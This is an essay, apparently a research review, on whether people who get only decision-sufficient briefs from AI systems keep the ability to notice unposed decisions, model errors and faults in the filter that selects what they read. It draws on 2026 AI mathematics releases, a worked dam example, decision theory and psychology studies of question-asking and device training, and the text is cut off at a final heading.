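# Decision-sufficient understanding and the human ability to raise new questions

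## What is decision-sufficient understanding, and what does it leave out?

AI systems now produce proofs, analyses and recommendations faster than people can read them. One proposal for keeping people in charge is to explain to each person only what the next decision depends on. Such a *decision-sufficient explanation* leads its reader to a choice as good as the one they would make knowing everything available. *Decision-sufficient understanding* is the understanding of a person who has received only such explanations. That person may choose well whenever somebody presents them with a choice, but it is less clear that they could notice a decision nobody has presented to them, a false assumption behind the advice, or a fault in the system that selects what they read. Little research tests this directly, and much of the argument on both sides draws on formal results and on experiments designed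 for other purposes.

Mathematics offers a recent case of the reading problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased AI model had produced most of the work. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the average effort behind a solution at about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model, and reports that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the papers establish. The day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted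 another 14 that had needed repairs by 10 October. They call such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier.

Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI can fix that, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it committed to better exposition in future releases. Even with better exposition, there would still be 722 manuscripts to read. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts the same problem across the economy, where AI work will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

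The release also contained something close to a natural example of a decision-sufficient explanation. Many of the results came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. (Leech and colleagues give 42% of the results, while Hindustan Times gives 127 problems, or about a third.) A mathematician who only wants to know whether to rely on a theorem can look at the certificate and skip the paper, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

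The clearest example of what the certificate leaves out is the proof that the same model produced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, but not the one in the paper. So a reader can probably rely on the certificate as a warrant for the theorem, but not for the written argument.

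In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 cases could use them for all sorts of new things. This is an expert's expectation, not a finding, but no certificate of truth provides the benefit he describes.

### The definition and its appeal

Let X stand for everything known when a decision falls due, ω for the actual state of the world, and B for the brief, which a person or a machine prepares from X. Let L(a, ω) be the loss from taking act a when the state is ω. Given X, every act has an expected loss, and at least one act has the smallest. Call the act that the reader picks on the strength of the brief a_B. The brief is decision-sufficient for that decision if, whatever X happens to contain,

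E[ L(a_B, ω) | X ] = min over a of E[ L(a, ω) | X ].

In words: the act chosen on the brief does as well, in expectation given everything known, as the best available act.

This standard measures the reader's choice against the best choice given the knowledge of the time, so a sufficient brief can still come before a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. It also requires no reasons, so a bare instruction meets it if the instruction is right and the reader follows it. Strictly speaking, then, someone could have decision-sufficient understanding of a domain and understand almost nothing about it. Most real briefs include some reasons, if only because readers want grounds for trusting them, but the definition requires only what the reader needs to make the choice.

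It also takes as given that somebody has already settled which acts are available, what the drawbacks of each are, which probabilities go into the expectation, and how to get from X to B. If any of these is wrong, a brief can be sufficient by its own standard and still fail the reader.

The proposal is still appealing because attention is scarce and nearly everybody already relies on briefs. A minister signs after reading a two-page summary, and a patient consents to an operation after a ten-minute talk. Reading the full report is often unrealistic. A mathematician with a free afternoon cannot read 722 manuscripts, and someone who tries to read everything may well choose worse than someone who reads one good page. Learning how a domain works also takes time away from decisions that are waiting.

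People can also sometimes act well without knowing why what they do works. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend human understanding as an indispensable aim of science, but they grant that medicine used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. They also consider the objection that scientists have always trusted what other people understand. They answer that a human expert's understanding remains inside the community, where others can question the expert and hold them accountable, whereas an AI result that no human understands leaves a gap. This answer seems right about a proof that nobody can follow, but it has less force against a brief if a specialist has read the full report and can defend it.

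### Two decisions at one dam

A brief can be flawless for one decision and harmful for another. In an invented example, a dam manager faces either heavy or light rain, and the dam's wall is either sound or cracked. The probability of a crack is 0.1, regardless of the rain. The full report covers both the rain and the wall.

The manager has to decide whether to open the spillway, the channel that lets water past the dam. Suppose a closed spillway in heavy rain causes a flood and a loss of 50, an open one in light rain wastes water worth 5, and the right setting causes no loss. These losses don't depend on the wall, so an AI system leaves it out of the brief. The brief is "heavy rain, open" in heavy rain and "light rain, keep closed" in light rain. A manager who follows it makes the same choice in both cases as one who reads the full report, including the part about the wall, so the brief loses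 nothing on this decision.

Now the manager must also decide whether to repair the wall for 10 or leave it alone and risk losing 80 if it is cracked.

| What the manager does about the wall | Cost if sound (probability 0.9) | Cost if cracked (probability 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 80 | 8 |
| Repair it only if it is cracked | 0 | 10 | 1 |

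Only someone who knows the state of the wall can choose the option in the last row. From the brief, the manager knows only the general chance of a crack, so he or she compares the repair cost of 10 with the expected cost of 8 for doing nothing, and leaves the wall alone. A manager who knew the wall's state would pay for a repair one time in ten, at an expected cost of 1. Relying on the brief therefore adds 7 to the expected cost for the wall and 0 for the spillway, although the manager reasons correctly in both cases.

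That figure of 7 assumes that the manager at least thinks about the wall. Suppose a repair cost 5 instead of 10. A manager who thought about the wall would repair it without knowing its state, since 5 is less than the expected loss of 8. A manager who never thought about it would leave it alone and bear that loss. Neither manager knows the wall's state, so the difference of 3 comes from not asking about it. Even if the repair costs 10, a manager who asks can send an engineer to inspect the wall, and comes out ahead on average as long as the inspection costs less than 7.

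Adding "wall cracked" or "wall sound" to the brief makes it sufficient for both decisions. But somebody had to think of the repair before anyone could add that line. Somebody will also have to think of the next decision, perhaps about the sluice gates or about warning the villages downstream, before the brief can cover it.

### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when a brief is safe for every decision, including the ones nobody has thought of. In plain terms, a brief serves every possible decision as well as the full report if and only if one can recover the report's information from the brief.

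To "recover" the full report here means to produce, from the brief alone and with random choices if needed, a substitute report that has the same statistical relation to the state of the world as the original. The substitute need not reproduce the wording, the duplicate readings or the random noise in the gauges. No procedure can do this for the dam. Starting from "heavy rain", one could write "cracked" into the substitute at random one time in ten, but the word would then appear as often when the wall is sound as when it is cracked. There must therefore be some decision for which the rain-only brief is worse than the full report, and the decision about the repair is one.

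A much shorter text can sometimes pass the test. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and only the coin's bias is unknown. The number of heads then contains all the information about the bias that the full sequence does, so knowing the order wouldn't improve any decision that depends on the bias. But this is true only if every toss had the same chance of landing heads. If someone had swapped the coin halfway through, the sequence might show mostly heads and then mostly tails, while the total would look ordinary. So even a brief that is sufficient for every decision is sufficient only under certain assumptions about the world, and the material it omits may include evidence against those assumptions.

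The theorem shows that compression alone, however clever, cannot turn a report bearing on many different choices into a few lines that serve all of them. It does not prove that briefs do harm. It doesn't measure how much a reader loses or how likely they are to face a decision for which the brief falls short, and "every possible decision" includes many that no one will ever face. It also assumes that the reader can extract everything from the full report without time or effort, which no one facing 722 manuscripts can do.

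### Broad understanding

*Broad understanding* means knowing how a domain works well enough to draw inferences, ask what-if questions, and recognise anomalies beyond the decision at hand. A person may have it even when they cannot have all the information.

The ability to raise new questions comes from the reader's understanding rather than from the brief. Suppose a newcomer who has learned only to carry out instructions and an engineer who knows how dams fail both read the words "heavy rain, open." Both open the spillway. The engineer also knows that heavy rain raises the reservoir and that a fuller reservoir presses harder on the wall, and so asks when anyone last inspected the wall. The engineer's training can't reveal whether the wall is cracked, but it gives a reason to check. The newcomer could have the complete inspection report and still lack the understanding to know which page matters.

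Heidari and Mohseni apply a related idea to a community rather than a single reader. They define understanding as a shared grasp of how and why the world works, shown by the ability to explain, predict and contest claims, and passed from one generation to the next. They divide it into comprehension (being able to explain a claim, its assumptions and its limits), critical assessment (being able to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (being able to keep exercising the skills without depending wholly on one AI system). They argue that heavy reliance on AI most readily erodes critical assessment and capability retention, but they don't measure this effect.

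Their paper opens with an imagined oracle that answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. They write that most people would use its answers, and should. The oracle is the ideal supplier of decision-sufficient explanations, but someone would still have to decide which questions to ask it, and nobody could carry on if it were gone. They attribute understanding to a group, so on their account not every dam manager would need to be an engineer. One engineer might serve several dams, if that engineer sees enough to become suspicious and has the standing to speak up.

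### What may go unnoticed

Someone who works from briefs may fail to notice an *unposed decision*, a choice that is open and matters but that nobody has put to the people entitled to make it. The repair of the wall is one until somebody mentions it. No false statement need reach the manager for this to happen. Every brief on the spillway can be correct, year after year, while the wall gets worse. (Being unable to conceive of a possibility at all is a harder case than never having been asked about it.)

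Questions that no one has posed often come up during research. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, who describes how people struggling with a problem make detours and end up answering questions that no one had thought to ask, whereas AI models "just skip to the end". She is describing how mathematicians work and does not claim to have compared them with AI models. There is also some sign that machines can pose questions themselves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suspected that the model had come up with them. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked.

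A *model error* is a false assumption about the world that the advice relies on. Suppose that the true probability of a crack is 0.3. The manager, who believes it is 0.1, compares 10 with 8 and leaves the wall alone. The real expected loss is 24, and a repair would have saved 14 of it. The manager was considering the right decision and did the arithmetic correctly. A more basic model error could be the assumption that the spillway decision depends on rain alone. If water rushing through the spillway would widen a crack beside it, then the state of the wall is also relevant, and "heavy rain, open" may be bad advice even for the decision it was meant for.

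Omissions can also come from the *relevance filter*, the system, usually an AI, that decides what reaches a person. It can fail even when the decision is on the agenda and the model of the world is accurate. For example, the manager asks about the wall and the inspection finds a crack, but the system files the finding under routine maintenance and leaves it out. The manager can't easily tell this from a model error, because both produce a brief with the same line missing. But when the model wrongly treats a fact as irrelevant, a filter that works as designed will drop it, and fixing the filter wouldn't help.

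One small study suggests how a reader can miss an omission. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who looked at partial explanations of an AI system's scores for credit-limit applications. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained, but when they wanted something it left out, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions without realising it. Access to further explanations did not reliably correct them. In an online test with 316 participants, a chatbot that spelled out what an explanation could not support did help people recognise the limits. The people in this study had been asked to look for the missing information, which a manager who trusts the brief has no particular reason to do. The gaps were also in explanations of how a model scores people, so the study applies to a suppressed inspection report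 only by analogy.

### Why a person might miss it

A person may miss an unposed decision, a model error or a filter fault because material they could have used was withheld. For example, in a later announcement, in late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reported that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Even skilled outsiders had the conclusion but no proof to examine. The October release had similar gaps. OpenAI had given its system some 4,000 problems and, when the papers came out, had not said which ones the system failed to solve.

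Another possibility is that the person never acquired the skill. A newcomer at the dam would notice a damp patch on the wall but not realize that it might matter. More disclosure would not help the newcomer, at least not without teaching. Some of the alarm among mathematicians is about this problem. The Week reports a widespread fear, so far without data behind it, that young people will no longer enter the field and that a whole generation will be missing.

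A person may also have had the skill and lost it because a machine now does the work, which is *deskilling* in the strict sense. An engineer who once read inspection reports every month, but has spent the last ten years acting on briefs, may no longer spot what used to be obvious. Heidari and Mohseni's concept of capability retention covers both this loss and the failure to train successors, so a community can fail their test even if no individual has forgotten anything.

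The causes can overlap, since withholding material for long enough leaves people nothing to practise on. But they need different remedies, and giving the manager the full report can help tell some of them apart. If the manager now finds the crack, the problem was that the information had been withheld. If the manager reads the whole report and still notices nothing wrong, the skill is probably missing, though haste or an overly long report could produce the same result. To tell a lost skill from one that never existed, we need a record of what the same person could do before the machine arrived. An experiment that compares people given a brief with people given the full report, in one sitting, can therefore detect the effect of withholding but not deskilling, which requires measuring the same people over time.

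## What must a person know to raise a question nobody has posed?

The newcomer at the dam could have the complete inspection report and still not ask about the crack. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly in students learning a new subject. The best-known experiment is Miyake and Norman's *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (1978), which appeared as a journal article the following year. Norman credits the idea and the work to Miyake in *In memory of Naomi Miyake* (2015), and adds that anyone who has read the title doesn't need to read the paper. But the paper's results support its title less firmly than he suggests, so it is still worth reading.

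### Learning a text editor

The idea came from a research seminar on computer techniques. The seminar was meant for beginners, but they asked few questions, while more expert programmers had many and dominated the discussion. Miyake and Norman reasoned that people who know far too little about the material have no framework for forming a question, and that people who already know it have no gaps to ask about. People should therefore ask the most questions about material somewhat beyond what they know.

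To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors and split them into four groups of 15. Two groups first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning to print, delete and add lines in one editor. All four groups then read a manual for a different editor, NED, on cards with a sentence or two each, and said aloud whatever questions and thoughts came to mind. The experimenter never answered their questions. One trained and one untrained group read an easy manual, which taught five commands in plain language and began with concrete examples. The other two read a hard manual, which taught seven commands and three special characters and began with abstract explanations.

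The main measure was the number of different concepts a reader asked to have clarified. Some people talk more than others, so Miyake and Norman first had everyone learn an unfamiliar board game from a deliberately obscure explanation. They then divided each person's count for the manual by 1.7 times the number of questions that person had asked about the game.

| Group | Concepts asked about, adjusted | Concepts asked about, raw | Questions about the board game |
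|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, easy manual | 2.1 | 15.1 | 4.7 |
| Trained, easy manual | 0.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Untrained, hard manual | 1.1 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Trained, hard manual | 1.8 | 15.3 | 5.5 |

As predicted, the adjusted counts show that the untrained readers asked about more concepts than the trained readers did on the easy manual and fewer on the hard one.

The raw counts show a weaker pattern. Untrained readers of the hard manual still asked about 12.5 concepts on average. Trained readers asked about 2.8 more, but the standard deviation in both groups is 7.6, so with 15 people in each group a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The interaction between training and difficulty is still statistically significant in the raw data, but it comes mostly from the easy manual, where trained readers asked about nine fewer concepts than untrained ones. The untrained readers of the hard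 manual had also asked the most questions about the board game, and dividing by that larger number lowers their adjusted score. Correcting for talkativeness is reasonable, and the groups did not differ significantly on the game. Still, the claim that people who know too little ask less depends a good deal on the correction.

Nobody rated how good the questions were. Miyake and Norman treat the count of concepts as partly a measure of quality, because a reader has to know what is missing to ask about it. But "Is NED a person?" is one of their examples of a question that counts in full. Readers also asked only about the text in front of them, such as what a sentence meant, whereas the dam manager would have to ask about something the manual never mentions.

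For someone who works from briefs, the result on the easy manual may matter more than the one in the paper's title. A good brief is meant to be easy to read, and on easy material less than an hour of training removed most of the questions. If briefs work the same way, which nobody seems to have tested, the people best able to question a brief would be the least puzzled by it. They might use the spare attention to think beyond the brief, or they might move on to the next one.

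### What knowledge does to questions

Later research has mostly contradicted the idea that questions peak at a middling level of knowledge. *Student Questioning* (van der Meij, 1994), a review of the field, reports that nine out of ten studies found a simpler relation, in which people who know less ask more. Van der Meij thinks it unfortunate that researchers still cite the peak so widely. One of his own classroom experiments shows that the number of questions pupils ask can be a poor measure of what they know. He and two students gave pupils exercises of a kind that the pupils had solved almost perfectly three days earlier. They expected slightly fewer requests for information but got nearly twice as many. The best predictor of how much a pupil asked was how much that pupil asked in ordinary lessons.

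Knowledge seems to have a more consistent effect on the kind of question people ask. In *Question asking*, van der Meij (1990) had fifth graders work out the meanings of words and let them ask a global question, a specific one or none. When pupils had to produce their own questions instead of choosing from prepared ones, those with little prior knowledge asked more global questions and fewer specific ones. His later review describes an experiment by August Flammer and colleagues in which people could ask for anything they needed to know before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more about the goal and organisation of the task. Several other studies suggest a similar effect.

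The difference would matter at the dam, where a newcomer uneasy about a damp patch may only think to ask "Is everything all right?", which "yes" would fully answer. An engineer who asks when the dam was last inspected is harder to satisfy with a vague reassurance.

Learners may also look further ahead as they gain experience. Robertson and Swartz (1987), in *Question Asking During Procedural Learning*, recorded 166 questions from six students learning to use a spreadsheet. At first, most questions reacted to something that had just happened, such as "Where did that go?" By the last trial, students asked more questions about what would happen if they did something. The study was very small and had no comparison group, but the shift is what one would expect if what-if questions draw on a model of how the system works.

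Arthur Graesser and Brent Olde, psychologists at the University of Memphis, studied a task closer to finding a fault. They and their colleagues had 108 participants read illustrated texts about everyday devices. The participants then learned that a device had failed (for example, the key turns in a lock but the bolt does not move) and wrote down questions about it. *Individual Differences in Reasoning about Broken Devices* (Lu, Olde and colleagues, 2001) reports that participants with a lot of technical knowledge asked about the one or two parts that could explain the failure and the causal links between them. Those with little technical knowledge asked about most of the parts, apparently hoping that one would be relevant. Graesser and Olde (2003) report that people who understood the devices better did not ask more questions, but more of their questions identified a plausible fault.

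Lu and colleagues then had 40 students ask questions aloud, for 90 seconds per device, while a camera tracked their eyes. The students' scores on a test of how the devices work correlated at 0.45 with the number of questions they asked about plausible faults. Personality also seems to have played a part. Students who scored high on openness, a trait related to creativity, asked 8.2 such questions over five devices, while those who scored low asked 5.5. Students with high knowledge of general science asked 7.7, and those with low knowledge asked 6.0. The sample is too small to rank the two influences, but it gives no reason to think that knowledge alone determines how many such questions a person asks.

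The students in these studies knew that something had broken and were asked to raise questions about it, but nobody tells the dam manager that anything is wrong. So the experiments show that understanding helps people locate a fault once they are looking for one, but not whether it prompts them to look.

In *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) found that the quality of students' questions was only a marginal sign of how well they understood research methods. In *The Role of Knowledge in Inquiry*, Tuval Raz and Yoed Kenett followed 68 undergraduates through a semester of introductory psychology. The students' questions about psychology became more original and complex, while their questions on general matters stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the ability to ask good questions is specific to a subject, though without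 a comparison group that didn't take the course, it is hard to be sure that the teaching caused the improvement. Students who asked better questions also tended to do worse on the multiple-choice exam. Such an exam consists of decisions posed by someone else, so in this course, at least, students who were better at raising their own questions were not better at choosing among given options.

People also have questions that they never voice. In *Question Asking During Tutoring* (1994), Graesser and Person list two obstacles: students have trouble recognising gaps in their knowledge unless they know the domain well, and they hold questions back for social reasons. In van der Meij's review, pupils worry about looking stupid or taking up the teacher's time, and in one of his studies those with low self-esteem were perplexed more often but did not ask more questions. If a newcomer suspects something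 about the wall but keeps quiet because the brief comes from a system that is nearly always right, their difficult thinking is wasted.

### Decisions and aims that people leave out

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes decision problems, which other people or circumstances force on someone, from *decision opportunities*, which people create by asking how they could get more of what they care about. He argues that most people wait for problems and then compare the available options. He recommends starting from one's objectives, since a manager who writes down "keep the dam standing" may then ask what could be done toward that this year, even if no one has called for a decision.

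The advice works only if people can say what their objectives are, and they are rather bad at this. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then to identify the relevant ones from a fuller list. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they rated the missing ones as almost as important as those they had listed. A case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm gave similar results.

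Part of the gap may come from the method, because ticking a sensible-looking item takes less thought than coming up with it. The importance ratings are evidence that this doesn't explain the whole gap, though people may also overrate an objective they have just read.

These participants recognised the missing objectives as soon as they saw them, so they had the relevant knowledge in the ordinary sense but lacked something to bring the objectives to mind. A person can therefore have the understanding that a question requires and still not ask it. A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), attributes the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, and not thinking deeply enough within that range to state each one. People listed more objectives, with no change in quality, when they were given the names of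 categories, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Other prompts, including sample objectives, helped less.

Van der Meij's fifth graders also responded to a prompt, asking many more questions when they first had to give a provisional answer. So a simple prompt can bring out some of the questions people fail to raise. But a category such as "condition of the structure" helps the dam manager only if someone has put it on the list, and that person needs to know roughly where trouble at a dam comes from.

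None of these experiments measured whether people notice an open decision. Overlooking an objective probably makes people more likely to overlook the decisions that would serve it, as Keeney's argument implies, but this is an inference.

### Possibilities outside the model

A harder case is a manager who has never considered that a wall can crack. The standard model in decision theory cannot represent such a person. It begins with a list of every state the world could be in. Information rules out some of these states, and the agent knows whatever is true in all those that remain. The model can easily represent a manager who is unsure whether the wall is sound, because the wall is sound in some of the remaining states and cracked in others. Never having thought of cracks is different from being unsure about them, and economists call it *unawareness*.

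In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that no amount of ingenuity will fit unawareness into a model of this type. They place three requirements on the concept:

- People who are unaware of a possibility do not know that it holds, and do not know that they do not know.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular possibility.
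- People who are unaware of a possibility are also unaware of being unaware of it.

In the standard model, an agent also knows anything that is true in every state. Suppose the manager is unaware of cracks. By the third requirement, the manager is also unaware of this unawareness. By the first requirement, the manager then does not know that they do not know of their unawareness. But by the second requirement, nobody can know of such unawareness, so "the manager does not know of their unawareness" is true in every state, and the manager must know it. This contradiction means that an agent in this model cannot be unaware of anything. Dropping the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state helps very little. As long as agents who know something also know whatever follows from it, an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing.

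The result concerns the standard model, and other mathematical models can represent unawareness. *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, uses several lists of states, some more detailed than others, so that an agent can reason within a less detailed list that omits distinctions present in the world.

The calculation of what the dam manager loses by relying on the brief used a standard model. Someone outside the story supplied the two states of the wall and the probability of 0.1. A manager who has never thought of cracks has no such probability, so cannot work out what an inspection is worth or see a reason to pay for one. If the wall aged and a crack became more likely, the loss would grow, but the manager would not react. The calculation also leaves out any danger that the person doing it has not thought of.

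Unawareness is also a reason to keep some lines that a decision-sufficient brief would leave out. The words "wall sound" change nothing the manager does this month, but they remind the manager that a wall can be unsound. Blackwell's theorem does not account for this benefit, because it compares reports for a reader who already has the full list of possible states.

A reminder of this kind may be enough for people like the participants who forgot half their objectives, but it probably isn't enough for a reader who has no idea what a cracked wall would do.

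### Understanding and the feeling of being finished

Philosophers have tried to say what such a reader is missing. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. People who have it can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do both for a similar case with different details. A manager who has only the instruction "heavy rain, open" may know what to do without having any of these abilities, while one who has them could work out what to do if the spillway jammed halfway.

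Hills's account explains well why understanding carries over to new cases. But every ability on the list starts from something the person already has, such as an explanation, a reason or a conclusion. The list does not include thinking of the jammed spillway in the first place. Someone could understand dams very well in Hills's sense and be completely incurious about them. People probably ask more what-if questions when they can make progress on the answers, but that is a psychological claim, and her account neither includes it nor depends on it.

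Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a matter enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity often serves as that signal, and so leads people to stop asking questions. But people can have the feeling without the understanding, and others can produce it in them on purpose. His main examples are conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything, and bureaucratic metrics, which make a complicated institution look simple. A clear and correct brief might have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The manager rightly feels that the question of the spillway is closed, and may come to feel the same way about the whole dam.

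Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment of his own. Person and colleagues provide some support for its premise. They found that when tutors asked students whether they understood, the students' answers were very misleading. This doesn't show whether a clear text makes people stop too early, but it does suggest that the sense of having understood is a poor guide to when to stop.

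If Nguyen is right, broad understanding also has a drawback. An engineer with a coherent picture of the dam may feel finished sooner than a confused newcomer. Norman recalls a later study in which Miyake asked novices and experts to explain how a sewing machine works, then kept asking why until even the most expert had to admit that they did not understand. The experts presumably felt that they understood sewing machines before she started, and she showed them otherwise with a question that takes hardly any knowledge of the machines to ask.

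### Questions from outsiders

Outsiders sometimes ask a question that insiders have missed. Edwin Land, the inventor of instant photography, used to say that in 1943 his three-year-old daughter asked why she could not see the picture he had just taken of her. She knew nothing about photographic chemistry, and perhaps she could ask only because she did not know that developing a film takes time. People remember stories like this because the question led to something, and they forget the many outsiders' questions that led nowhere, so we can't judge from these stories how often outsiders find what insiders missed. But a single true case shows that a person can raise a new question without broad understanding.

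Something weaker does seem to be necessary, because every question has presuppositions, as van der Meij points out. Anyone who asks whether the Queen of the Netherlands has red hair assumes that there is a queen and that she has hair. To ask whether the wall is cracked, the manager must know that the dam has a wall and that walls can crack, which even a child could know. "Why?" and "What have I not asked about?" presuppose even less. But these are global questions, the kind that van der Meij's less knowledgeable pupils fell back on, and whoever answers them has to do most of the work.

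Broad understanding probably helps most by reducing the number of questions a person has to ask before reaching one that matters. The participants who knew little about machines went through nearly all the parts of a device, which is workable for a door lock but not for a dam with thousands of parts. A manager who asked about each part would soon use up the attention that briefs are supposed to save, and might not recognise the worrying answer when it came. Land's daughter didn't need to judge whether her question was a good one, because her father knew enough chemistry to see that it was. A newcomer who can question only the system that wrote the brief has to hope that the system will recognise a good question too.

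## Do people taught only what to do cope with situations nobody foresaw?

Someone who cannot think of the right question may still cope if they can work out what to do when the usual instruction fails. Psychologists and engineers have tested whether this requires knowing how a system works, mostly to decide what to include in training courses. They compared people who learned procedures with people who learned the underlying mechanism. A set of procedures covers more situations than a single brief, but both give instructions without the reasons, so these experiments are the closest laboratory equivalent to decision-sufficient explanation.

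Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, describe two experiments in which knowing the mechanism helped, though not everywhere. That it would help at all wasn't obvious, since, as they point out, almost everybody can make an overseas phone call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

### The phaser panel

In the first experiment, 40 people learned to operate a panel with a few switches, buttons and lights so that one of the lights flashed. Half of them first learned that the panel fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster to two accumulators, and a selector determined which accumulator fed the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on a wall diagram that showed which control or light belonged to which part. The other half heard nothing about what was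 inside. Everyone then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

People who knew the mechanism learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, while the others took 270. This saved about 13 minutes over ten procedures, but learning the mechanism had taken 19 minutes, so the explanation did not save time overall during training. Across three tests after training, the people who knew the mechanism carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67% for the others. After a week the gap was smaller, at 78% against 71%.

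Kieras and Bovair had designed four of the procedures to be inefficient. In the test a week later, when nobody mentioned shortcuts, people who knew the mechanism took a shortcut 48% of the times one was possible, and the others did so 16% of the time. Of these experiments' results, this comes closest to people making a decision nobody had posed to them. But the experimenters had asked everyone to look for shortcuts the week before, so it isn't a pure case.

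On seven of the ten procedures, training time did not differ reliably between people who had studied the diagram and people who had never seen it. In one malfunction, the phasers themselves had failed. A lit indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the second one. Anyone who understood the diagram could have inferred this, yet a week after training, only two of the 18 people who had studied it handled the malfunction correctly, compared with four of the 19 who had not. The diagram group also gave up too early more often. In roughly 50 trials, compared with 15 in the other group, they wrongly decided that the panel could not work and did not press the button that would have tested it.

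The malfunctions were unusual but not unforeseen, since everyone had practised a procedure for each one. In the second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the eight malfunctions, the five who knew the mechanism averaged 9.2 actions per malfunction, and the five who did not averaged 23.1. Many of the extra actions, such as pressing the button for one accumulator while the selector pointed to the other, made no sense to anyone who knew the connections. By their third run, though, the people who did not know the mechanism needed only 8.2 actions per malfunction, about as many as the others had needed on their second.

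People without an explanation coped by trial and error, and their procedures ended up just as good as those of people who had one. Trial and error works on a panel where a wrong move does no harm and the result appears at once, but a dam manager can't try 23 spillway settings during a storm.

### Connections and principles

The phaser story contained several kinds of knowledge, which Kieras (1984) separated in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. He gave 30 people different amounts of information about the panel and had them work out what to do in ten situations, eight of which involved a malfunction.

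| What people learned beforehand | Number of people | Average actions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layout of the panel | 5 | 24.3 |
| The phaser story and its principles, without the controls | 5 | 17.7 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, without the story | 10 | 6.3 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, with the story | 10 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections accounted for nearly all the difference. People in the second row had studied a text of similar length on the imaginary physics of phasers and passed a quiz on it. They needed somewhat fewer actions than people who had learned only the layout, but with five people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show that knowledge of real physics is useless, because this physics was invented.

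Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing about a mechanism helps when people can use that knowledge to work out the next step, and that the knowledge can be quite shallow. Nobody needed to know how an accumulator stores energy. If the same holds at the dam, a manager may benefit more from one sentence saying that the spillway channel runs right beside the wall than from a course in hydraulics. A brief could easily include such a sentence, but someone has to choose it, and a different emergency would require a different one.

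A study of calculator users in the early 1980s had a similar result. Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught one group of students the key presses for standard calculations, and gave another group instructions that explained how the calculator stores numbers. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on what software users know, the two groups performed identically on standard problems, but the second group did better on new ones. This is consistent with the idea that procedures are enough until a problem comes up that they don't cover.

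Teaching people a model also has limits. The same review describes an experiment by Schlager and Ogden, who taught students to write database queries. Some students learned a method and others learned a model of the system. Both kinds of teaching sped up learning for queries that fitted what had been taught, but both groups made mistakes on queries that did not fit. The review calls the overall benefits of teaching people a model unclear.

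People who learn only procedures also form theories about how a system works. Most of Kieras and Bovair's rote learners, for example, worked out which switch turned the power on. But these theories can stay wrong for years. Mayer and Bayman found that students who had used calculators for a long time still disagreed about which key press makes the machine carry out a calculation. A manager who works from briefs will probably also form a theory of how the dam works, and may never find a reason in the briefs to correct it.

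### A plant where principles did not help

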